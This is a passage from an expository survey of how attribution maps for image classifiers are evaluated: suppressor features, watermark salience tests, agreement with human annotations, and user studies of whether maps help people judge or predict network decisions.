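The best score is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. The second feature is called a suppressor because it carries no information about the label by itself, but the network can use it to remove the disturbance from x₁. If d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, replacing x₂ with zero lowers the accuracy from 100 to 63 per cent.

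For z = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the score is 1. The gradient is (1, −1). Gradient×Input, occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give (4, −3). These methods disagreed in the earlier example, but here they all give x₂ a large negative attribution.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case against marking x₂. It adopts a rule from earlier work by Wilming and colleagues that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Without such a rule, a doctor who sees x₂ marked may look for the disease in a part of the scan that contains no trace of it. An engineer may try to correct a network for using x₂ and make the network worse. Someone who wants to change the underlying condition gains nothing by changing x₂.

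The case for marking x₂ is based on the network instead of the data. Hesse and colleagues, for example, say that an explanation should approximate the model's causal structure, and they measure this by intervening on the input. By that standard x₂ matters, because changing it changes the score. A map that left out x₂ would mislead an engineer who needs to know what will happen if the sensor for x₂ fails.

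The statistical rule can also wrongly reject features that interact. Suppose the label is 1 when two features have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, with all four combinations equally likely. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A rule that tests one feature at a time would reject both. Distinguishing this case from the suppressor requires knowing how the data arose, since both features here determine the label, while d has no connection with it.

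It therefore seems best to mark x₂ in a map that explains the network, but not to treat the mark as evidence about the label. If labelled data are available, we can check whether a feature's attribution changes with the label. In the example with d = 3, the attribution of x₂ is −3 whether z is 1 or −1, while that of x₁ changes from 4 to 2. Over many cases, the attributions of x₂ have the same average in both classes. Clark and colleagues similarly recommend combining a model with statistical tests of single features, though such tests would miss the interaction in the last example.

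This dispute affects how to read benchmarks that take the informative pixels as the right answer. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is one such benchmark, with one linear and three nonlinear problems in which small shapes like Tetris pieces determine the class. It tested many attribution methods on three network designs, and popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. Different designs could also produce very different maps for the same problem. The networks may use the background to remove noise, in which case some of the attribution outside the shapes correctly shows what the network uses, even though those pixels don't determine the class.

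### Watermarks that stand out

The success of an edge detector also raises the possibility that maps mark whatever stands out in an image. Clark and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a bright, translucent watermark. They trained small convolutional ReLU networks on three versions of the data. In the first, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each class. The third had no watermarks.

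A map might mark the watermark for several reasons. If the reason is that the watermark is informative, attribution should be much higher in the first version. If the reason is suppression, attribution should be higher in the second version than in the third. If the reason is novelty, only networks that have never seen a watermark should give it a lot of attribution. If the reason is visual salience, all three versions should give similar results, with high attribution wherever a watermark is visible.

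Networks trained on the two versions learned different things. Those trained on the first version had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar images. (AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.) Their AUROC fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

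The maps reflected this difference only faintly. The table shows the average attribution of a watermark pixel divided by that of a pixel in the whole image, for cats with a watermark:

| Method | Watermark predicts the class | Watermark equally common | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
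| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = −1) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the values for the same area were close to 1. Across all the images, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation, depending on the method. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two versions, they found that whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. They conclude that the maps depend mainly on salience and little on what the network has learned.

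The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. All the maps used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counts as evidence for or against a dog. Absolute values also hid real changes in the maps in the randomisation tests. The high values in the last column may also be faithful, because an unfamiliar bright shape can disturb a network, and the networks in that column did lose some accuracy when watermarks appeared. Since every test image exists with and without the watermark, one could compare the attribution with the change in the logit to check whether watermarks that score highly also influence the output.

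Despite these objections, a map that marks a watermark is still weak evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut, because a map from a network without that shortcut would look much the same. Comparing the network's accuracy with and without the watermark is a more reliable test.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles and measured how much attribution went to the lightness channel. Every method except Deconvolution gave this channel more attribution when images were brighter and less when they were darker, even though the two changes were equally common in training. Deconvolution reacted to both changes, but only when brightness had helped predict the class.

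Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures and the accuracy of the networks were essentially the same as before. But with LRP-ε and GradientSHAP, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks, which showed no visible shift. Deconvolution still gave watermarked areas more attribution, as did LRP-αβ in the first and third versions of the data. The paper describes the LRP-αβ result for the second version inconsistently.

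The two LRP rules therefore reacted in opposite ways to the same watermark. The difference may come from their formulas. LRP-ε, like Gradient×Input, multiplies by the pixel value. Inversion changes a bright pixel from 0.9 to 0.1, so if the gradient stays the same size, the pixel's attribution shrinks to a ninth. Under the αβ rule, a uniform change in pixel values largely cancels in the division, so the map depends more on which units the watermark's edges activate.

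## Comparing maps with what people mark or prefer

Ordinary photographs and scans have no known correct attribution, so many researchers ask people which parts of an image matter and compare their answers with an attribution map. This comparison measures plausibility, and a developer can use it to judge whether a map will make sense to its readers. A close match is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the same parts of the image as people do, which is usually unknown.

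### Collecting the judgements

People can mark an image before they see any map, or they can judge a finished map. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, point out that judgements of finished maps apply only to those maps, and that seeing a map can bias the viewer. Researchers can reuse marks made on the bare image for every new method.

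In an earlier collection of 100 ImageNet photographs, ten people per image outlined the area they most needed to recognise the object. Adding up the outlined areas gives a graded human map, in which the pixels that most people included have the highest values. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, extended this to 1,100 photographs, also with ten people per image. Both projects then removed everything outside the object's outline to correct drawing errors, so the background counts as unimportant even where annotators deliberately included it.

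*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes two games that give people a reason to mark only the parts of a photograph that help identify the object. The parts a player marks appear on a blank canvas for a partner, who has to recognise the object as quickly as possible. In Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, the partner is a person. In ClickMe, which covers 196,499 images, the partner is the ReLU network VGG16, so the human maps may partly reflect what players found to work on VGG16.

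*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) checks the maps of three kinds of network against eye-tracking records of where people look. Eye tracking doesn't require people to know what they rely on, but people also look at things that turn out not to matter. For medical scans, researchers usually ask specialists to outline the abnormality.

### Scoring the overlap

A human outline either includes a pixel or doesn't, while an attribution map has many levels, so most scores need a threshold that turns the map into an area. Suppose the map's area has 40 pixels, the human outline encloses 60, and they share 20. Precision is the share of the map's area that people marked, 20/40 = 0.5. Recall is the share of the human area that the map covers, 20/60 = 0.33. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared pixels by all the pixels in either area, 20/80 = 0.25. When Mohseni and Ragan compared LIME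 maps of Inception v3 with their human maps, precision was 0.39 and recall 0.58, so the LIME maps included a lot that nobody had marked.

The pointing game needs no threshold. Neither does rank correlation, which also uses all the levels of a graded human map.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Fel and colleagues randomly split the ClickMe players into two halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' average maps each time. The mean correlation was 0.66, and they divided every network's score by it. A network with "38 per cent alignment" therefore has a correlation of about 0.25 with the human maps.

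The ceiling is probably higher than 0.66. Each half averages fewer people, so its map is noisier than the full average that the networks are compared with. By the Spearman–Brown correction, a map that matched the underlying human average perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the observed one. Using 0.89 as the ceiling would lower the 38 per cent figure to 28 per cent. The order of the networks would stay the same, because all their scores are divided by the same number.

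### Chest X-rays outlined by radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared attribution maps with outlines that two radiologists had drawn for ten kinds of finding. To measure how closely people could match these reference outlines, they had other radiologists outline the same findings independently.

The comparison covered seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. All seven ran on DenseNet121, a ReLU network, and three also ran on ResNet152 and Inception-v4. Each map came from an ensemble of 30 networks. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally came closest to the reference, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists.

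Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 27 per cent lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29 per cent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 and 66 per cent. It was generally wide for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one image. Grad-CAM's coarseness can explain part of this. Its map for DenseNet121 has one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, so it can't trace a small lesion, whichever pixels the network uses.

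For two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists, by 56 per cent for consolidation. Agreement between people is therefore not a strict upper limit on a map's score. Where an abnormality has no clear edge, two specialists may draw quite different outlines, and a smooth patch in the middle can overlap with the reference more than their outlines overlap with each other. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

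The classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the map. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the AUROC was 0.969, but the map's highest-valued pixel fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the attribution method could cause such failures.

### What ratings and choices reward

People's ratings of finished maps follow human maps only loosely. Mohseni, Block and Ragan made Grad-CAM maps of VGG-19, another ReLU network, for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They asked 200 people to rate how well each map explained the animal in the picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how closely a map matched ten annotators' marks, and at 0.27 with how closely it matched the animal's outline. The correlation with the marks was probably higher because annotators, like raters, cared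 more about faces than about the rest of the body. Still, how closely a map matched the marks accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

Raters lowered their scores more when a map missed part of the animal than when it marked the background. This makes the ratings less useful for finding shortcuts the network relies on, because a map that marks both the dog and a watermark would still score almost as well. No rating was below 3, although some maps matched the human marks very badly. Raters also scored LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and how well the maps matched the human marks did not explain the difference.

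*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) used forced choices to support a new removal test. In this test, an image generator repaints the 10 to 50 per cent of an image that a map ranks highest as the network's second most likely class. The map scores a point if the network then predicts that class, but the score is reduced if the method's new map for that class falls outside both the repainted area and the area the method marked before.

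On the convolutional networks, the older tests (deleting, blurring or averaging pixels) ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new one ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. FullGrad is a gradient method that includes the contribution of the biases. For each older test, on both a ResNet and a transformer, Cohen and colleagues sampled ten images on which that test and the new one gave different maps the better score. Twenty-two people gave 656 answers about which of the two maps better fitted the image and the prediction. They overwhelmingly chose the map that the new test scored better, and they agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

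Cohen and colleagues conclude that a map can be both faithful and plausible, and that their test detects both. The participants' preference seems well supported, but it comes from images selected because the tests disagreed, so it is little guide to how often they do. The inference from preference to faithfulness is weaker, because the participants saw an image, a class and two maps, and could not know what the network used.

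The new test and the participants might also agree simply because both favour compact areas. The generator repaints scattered pixels poorly, so the researchers average each map over patches before repainting, and a speckled SmoothGrad map loses much of its detail. The deduction for misplaced maps doesn't correct for this preference. A method that marked the centre of every image would never incur the deduction, because its map would be the same before and after repainting. It would score whenever repainting the centre changed the prediction, and many viewers would find its maps reasonable.

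### What a mismatch can mean

When a map highlights grass and people mark the dog, the map may be wrong, or the network may be using the grass. People's marks may also leave out parts of the image that they use themselves.

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) treated maps of human attention as attribution maps and scored their faithfulness to image classifiers. The human maps scored lower than Grad-CAM-type maps. Maps of people's attention while they explained a classification scored higher than maps of their attention while they classified, so the result also depends on the task people are given. On this evidence, imitating human attention would make a method more plausible but not more faithful, as the paper also suggests.

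It helps to know where the rest of the attribution falls. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) measures the share of a Grad-CAM map inside the tumour, inside the brain and in the outer tenth of the image. A radiologist's disagreement about where the tumour ends can't explain a large share in the border. Covering the border and recording the change in the score would show whether the network uses it.

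Running several methods on one network doesn't settle which map to choose. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) evaluates six methods on the ReLU networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using eight annotated datasets. It sensibly measures the match with annotations separately from faithfulness, because the method that matches people best may hide the network's reliance on the wrong features. Some of the annotations are only stand-ins for human judgements of importance, such as the outline of the whole animal for cats and dogs.

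Comparing the same method on different networks is more informative. Suppose we know from tests with swapped backgrounds that one network recognises dogs by the grass and another by the dog itself. A faithful method and a method that simply outlines the main object might put these shares of their attribution on the area people marked:

| Method | Network that uses the grass | Network that uses the dog |
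|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the network | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Outlines the main object | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The outline looks like the better explanation when we see only the first network. Comparing the two networks shows that only the faithful method responds to what the network learned. If a method marked the grass in both networks, the error would be in the method.

### One method on 84 networks

Fel and colleagues computed gradient maps for 84 image classifiers and correlated them with ClickMe maps. People mostly marked parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the spade of a shovel. The networks' maps highlighted more of the surroundings. DenseNet121 matched people best, with an alignment of 38 per cent of the human ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8 per cent, had an alignment of 22 per cent, the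 same as BagNet33, which was only 63 per cent accurate.

Half of the 84 networks failed to beat a control that used the average ClickMe map for every image. People tend to mark the middle of an image, so a fixed blob in the centre predicts their marks fairly well. Reports of a match with human maps should include this control.

The attribution method was the same for every network, so it can't explain the differences between them. The decline also appeared with Clicktionary, so it doesn't depend on VGG16 being the partner. But gradients are noisier in some networks than in others, and noise lowers a correlation even if the network relies on the right part of the image. The maps alone therefore can't show that accurate networks use less human-like features.

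Fel and colleagues avoided the problem in a separate experiment that needed no attribution maps of the networks. They took the 200 Clicktionary images and revealed between 1 and 100 per cent of the pixels people had marked as important, on a background of noise. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to see each image and decide whether it showed an animal, and gave the networks the same images. The more accurate networks again tended to be less like people, this time in how quickly their decisions improved as more of the important pixels appeared. At least part of the mismatch in the maps therefore probably comes from the networks.

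Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match people, using a "neural harmonizer" that penalizes differences between the gradient map and the ClickMe map at several resolutions. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 4 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved in both alignment and accuracy.

A network could in principle satisfy this penalty without changing any decision, by adding the same function to every logit. The experiment with partly revealed images suggests that the training did more than this, because the harmonised networks also came closer to human decisions, although they weren't trained to. An ordinary VGG16 and its harmonised version would make a good pair for testing other attribution methods, whose maps ought to move towards the human maps as well. The test would have to exclude the gradient, because the training targeted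 it directly.

### Gradients that look meaningful

Training a network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs can also make its gradient maps resemble objects, even without any human maps in training. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) likewise links robustness to explanations that match human reasoning, particularly in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does.

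Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Their idea is that these networks resist changes that lead away from realistic images more than changes that lead from one realistic image to another. A classifier with two inputs shows how training can bring this about. Suppose x₁ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, x₂ is 0 in every image, and a positive score means "dog". The network

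f = x₁ + 5x₂

classifies everything correctly, and ordinary training has little reason to change the 5, because x₂ never varies. The gradient is (1, 5), so the map highlights a feature that carries no information about any real image.

Robust training uses the worst input within a given distance, here 0.1. For a dog, the worst score is 1 − 0.1·√(1² + 5²) = 0.49. With a weight of 0 on x₂, the worst score would be 0.90, so training pushes that weight towards 0. The weight on x₁ has to stay because the class depends on x₁. The gradient becomes (1, 0), which points from cats to dogs. In a real image classifier, the corresponding direction changes the picture towards something realistic, and people recognise an object in it.

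Each gradient is exactly faithful to its own network. In the ordinary network, lowering x₂ by 0.21 changes the classification from dog to cat, and the map (1, 5) correctly shows this sensitivity to x₂. The better-looking map comes from a different network, so it is not evidence against the first map. Averaging over noise or softening the gates can also make a map look cleaner, without changing the network.

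There is still a case for treating a meaningful-looking gradient as evidence. In a plain gradient, with no smoothing or special backward rule, an object can appear only if the score responds to its pixels. Robust training also tends to keep the gradient similar over a wider neighbourhood, so the map describes larger changes to the image more accurately. In the BlockMNIST test, where the right answer was known, the gradients of robustly trained networks concentrated on the digit.

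However, a map can also take structure from the image itself, as happens with Guided Backpropagation and even with the gradient of an untrained network. The part of a gradient that all the logits share can also make it resemble a typical dog. Robustness does not guarantee a close match with people either. Thirteen of the networks in the ClickMe comparison were trained against noise or malicious changes, and none of them exceeded DenseNet121's 38 per cent.

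So a meaningful-looking gradient is modest evidence that the network responds to the object, but it doesn't show that one attribution method is more faithful than another. Researchers easily confuse the two. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM and a region-based method called XRAI gave chest X-ray maps that looked more focused to the researchers. But in a test that keeps only the parts of the image a map ranks highest and records the prediction score, they scored 0.594 and 0.610, lower than a random mask, which scored 0.683. The paper advises caution about the test, but the results equally justify caution about the visual impression. Repeating the test with a different replacement for the hidden parts would help show which of the two is misleading.

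## Testing whether maps help people with a task

A map can match people's expectations without helping them do a task. To test whether maps help, researchers give people a task with a right answer and compare those who see maps with those who don't.

### Setting up the test

Three kinds of task are common:

- **Predicting the output.** People study examples of what the network does and then predict its answers for new images.
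- **Judging the output.** People see an image and the network's answer, and accept or reject it.
- **Finding a flaw.** Researchers train a network to rely on something it shouldn't, such as a caption, and people try to work out what it relies on.

Each task needs a comparison group that does it without maps. Some studies also include maps made without using the network, such as the output of a program that marks the most eye-catching object. If these help as much as attribution maps, the benefit comes from directing people's attention rather than from information about the network.

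The study should measure the accuracy of people's decisions, because their trust in the classifier and agreement with it can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images. Without maps, people accept 72 of its right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they make 82 correct decisions (72 acceptances and 10 rejections). With maps, they accept 78 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They agree with the classifier 96 times instead of 82, but make only 80 correct decisions. Trust ratings wouldn't reveal this loss. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, but they did no task that could show whether that trust was justified.

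### Predicting what the network will answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw an LRP-αβ map of each of the 12 images (α = 2, β = 1, in the notation where α − β = 1), but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about. A map of the test image can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the network works.

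People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them (p = 0.045). The difference amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Given the spread of individual scores, the true benefit could range from almost nothing to about 11 percentage points.

The network classified 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, 6 correctly and 4 wrongly. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, higher than either group's average. The maps helped, but people were still poor at predicting when the network would fail.

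Judging by the published averages, nearly all of the gain came on images the network got wrong. When the network missed an animal, people with maps predicted the miss 43.8 per cent of the time, and people without maps roughly 30 per cent. When the network was right, both groups scored close to 80 per cent. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases.

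The maps also changed what people thought the network was using. Features of the animal, such as ears and legs, made up 84 per cent of what people listed when they had maps and 55 per cent when they didn't. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a network may depend on properties such as contrast, which a map can't assign to particular pixels, so the maps may have drawn attention away from real causes.

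In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues express the benefit as a ratio:

Utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

If people score 75 per cent after training with maps and 60 per cent after training without them, the utility is 1.25. Participants saw the maps while learning how the network behaved but not during the test. The benefit depended on the dataset:

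| Images | What people had to work out | Did maps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | That the network relied on the background | Yes |
| Two similar kinds of leaf | Which details the network used to tell them apart | Yes |
| Two similar species of fox | Why the network confused them | No |

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, suggests that the maps didn't help with the foxes because they looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. If the network uses the face to identify both species, a bright patch on the face can't explain why it chose the wrong one. People made worse predictions with maps that didn't depend on the network than with no maps, so the benefit on the other tasks didn't come just from highlighting part of the image.

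### Spotting wrong answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 lay people on a more practical task. Participants saw an image, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

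| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most eye-catching object, ignoring the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation, a removal method, searches for the small area that best preserves the network's confidence. On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, and people did better with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest images than with confidence scores alone. They also did slightly worse with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant.

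The network was wrong on two thirds of these images, and half of those errors were on pictures the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore score about 67 per cent, which is better than any group did on dog breeds. According to Nguyen and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong labels for the altered dog images, because a heatmap often marks a broad part of a dog's body without showing what distinguishes the breed.

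The results look better for maps when the researchers leave out the altered images and weight the others by how often they occur in practice. On ImageNet, a fixed rule that accepted labels above a set confidence level was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People with confidence scores reached 84.8 per cent, and people who also had heatmaps reached up to 88.8 per cent. But people given heatmaps made without using the network also beat the fixed rule by at least about 6 points, so much of this gain may have come from drawing people's attention to the object. On unaltered dog photographs, the fixed rule was right 81.1 per cent of the time, and people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse. Only the group with nearest images did better, at 82.9 per cent.

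HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also found that maps could lead people to accept wrong predictions. In one task, Müller reports, participants chose among four classes, each shown with its own map and only a generic label such as "class 1". They did better than guessing overall, though not in every condition. Guessing is a weak comparison here because only the maps distinguished the four options.

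### Finding what the network relies on

Attribution maps seem naturally suited to finding a hidden flaw in a network, since they should highlight the wrong part of the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word printed on them. The word always named the object in one training set, while random words replaced some or all of the correct ones in others. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without printed words to see whether it relied on the picture or the word.

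Fifty people looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the right answer, the other's did not, a disagreement that the average doesn't show.

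With six ratings per person, the margin of error on the 52 per cent is at least 6 points, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. It also doesn't describe a group that worked without maps, and 50 per cent may be the wrong figure to compare with. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, whatever captions they were trained on, so people who assumed that pictures matter more would have been right about cabs without seeing a map.

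Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022) asked people how strongly they would recommend a classifier for sale. According to Müller, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a faulty classifier, though they didn't fully reject it, and more willing to recommend a sound one. The maps helped when the network had learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the class, but not when the fault was wrong training labels, weights reset to random values or test images unlike the training data. With those other faults, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

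Even reliance on an accompanying feature is hard to find when nobody knows which feature to look for. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022) addresses this problem. Someone who suspects that the network relies on a watermark can check whether the maps highlight it, but someone without that suspicion can easily overlook a highlighted corner. Researchers who plant an obvious flaw and tell people what kind of flaw to look for therefore make the task easier than in practice.

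In two other studies, professional developers told interviewers that maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a network uses. Müller warns that developers may find an apparent problem in a few maps and stop looking for others. It is safer for them to treat what a map shows as a suspicion, which they can then test by changing the suspected feature and recording the network's output.

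### When maps help

Müller reviewed 68 user studies, from 52 publications, that measured people's performance with maps of real image classifiers. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 55 per cent found a benefit, 70 per cent found no effect and 30 per cent found harm. These add up to more than 100 per cent because a study could find different effects in different conditions. The percentages show how often each effect was found, not how large it was, so they can't be used to calculate an average benefit.

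The task explains much of the variation:

| Task | Effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Finding a bug or bias in the network | Most consistent benefit |
| Learning which details the network uses to tell similar classes apart | Benefit in both studies |
| Understanding why the network confuses similar classes | No benefit |
| Naming everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying medical or sonar images as an expert | Usually no benefit |
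| Learning to recognise unfamiliar categories, with maps as feedback | Benefit |

Müller's explanation is that a map shows where the network's evidence is but not what it is. This is enough when the location reveals the problem, such as snow behind a husky. It isn't enough for tasks like estimating age from a face, because people already know to look at the wrinkles and need to know how many years they represent.

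Maps helped people understand the network mostly when its answer was wrong, but helped them classify images only when its answer was right. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' accuracy when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. A radiologist using a similar map would therefore need to know how it affects their reading of healthy scans as well as diseased ones, because screening produces far more healthy scans.

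The attribution method mattered less than the task, though it sometimes determined whether the maps helped. Grad-CAM helped people report whether a network relied on a flaw in the data, while people with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. Ordinary maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. Müller warns that researchers often designed these comparisons to show off a new method.

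Fel, who worked on the study of huskies, leaves and foxes, similarly concludes in his thesis that attribution maps are sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies add detail but don't overturn this pattern. The most informative, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), controlled exactly how accurate the explanations were. Its 200 participants saw graphs of a signal over time that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heatmap marked the part of the signal that supposedly decided the class. Depending on the group, it overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the part that actually decided the class. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

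Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Errors in the heatmaps reduced the number who did, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

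This is good evidence that accuracy matters, because only the overlap differed between the groups. But every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show how much heatmaps help compared with having no heatmap. Its simulated AI also followed a fixed rule, whereas a trained network may use several features that interact.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that saliency maps may help experts who already have explanations in terms of concepts, which are features that people can name. Experts who saw both reached an accuracy of 81.7 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for those who saw only the concept explanations. The sample was too small to establish that the maps made a difference (one-tailed p = 0.09).

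Similar training examples remain a strong alternative to maps. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people judged a model's predictions more accurately when a feature-guided method chose the examples than when ordinary nearest-neighbour search did. The reported comparison had no heatmap group, but the result suggests that better examples could widen the lead over heatmaps that Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet.

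*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether maps contain the information people would need to spot errors by chest X-ray classifiers. It found that the maps changed between hospitals but did not identify errors. For the convolutional network, the link between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another, so a doctor who learned to trust plausible maps at the first hospital would be misled at the second.

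One kind of map has a built-in limit. Many networks average the outputs of their last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the logits. If Aₖ(p) is the output of channel k at position p, wₖ is its weight for the class and b is a constant, then

score = average over p of [Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)] + b

The expression in square brackets is the class activation map. Its average is the score minus a constant, so a map that is brighter overall shows only that the score is high. The paper therefore concludes that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision it explains. The paper also cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

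### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

On present evidence, localisation scores can't replace a test with people, because they don't reliably predict how well people perform with a map. Nguyen and colleagues compared three of these scores with how often people correctly judged whether the network's label was right. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a score that counts a map as correct if its box overlaps enough with the object's. For Grad-CAM on dog images and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Even the highest correlation accounts for only 5 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy.

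The true correlation could be somewhat stronger than the measured 0.22. Only about two people judged each image with a given kind of map, so an image's measured accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If the true accuracy averaged 75 per cent across images, with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.6 with these measurements. Correcting for this would raise 0.22 to about 0.37, which is still too weak for choosing a map. The comparison also covered only images the network had classified correctly, so we can't tell from it whether the scores predict how well maps help people spot errors.

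Faithfulness scores, such as those based on deleting pixels, have done no better. Colin and colleagues found that these scores did not predict which maps helped people anticipate the network's answers. Baer and colleagues note that on some of the datasets, better scores were even associated with worse predictions by people. They suggest this may be because a faithful map can be too complex to learn from. They also describe a study in which Kares and colleagues compared three attribution methods on ImageNet and found that the best method depended on whether they used people's ratings, people's performance or automatic scores.

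Faithfulness can still matter despite these results. When Baer and colleagues varied only the accuracy of the explanation, large errors reduced people's understanding. Differences between established methods may be too small to have a visible effect, or other properties of the maps may outweigh them. The effect of changing the replacement in removal tests also shows that automatic scores are imperfect measures of faithfulness. These scores can still rule out a map that badly misrepresents the network, but a slightly higher score is no reason to expect people to make better decisions.

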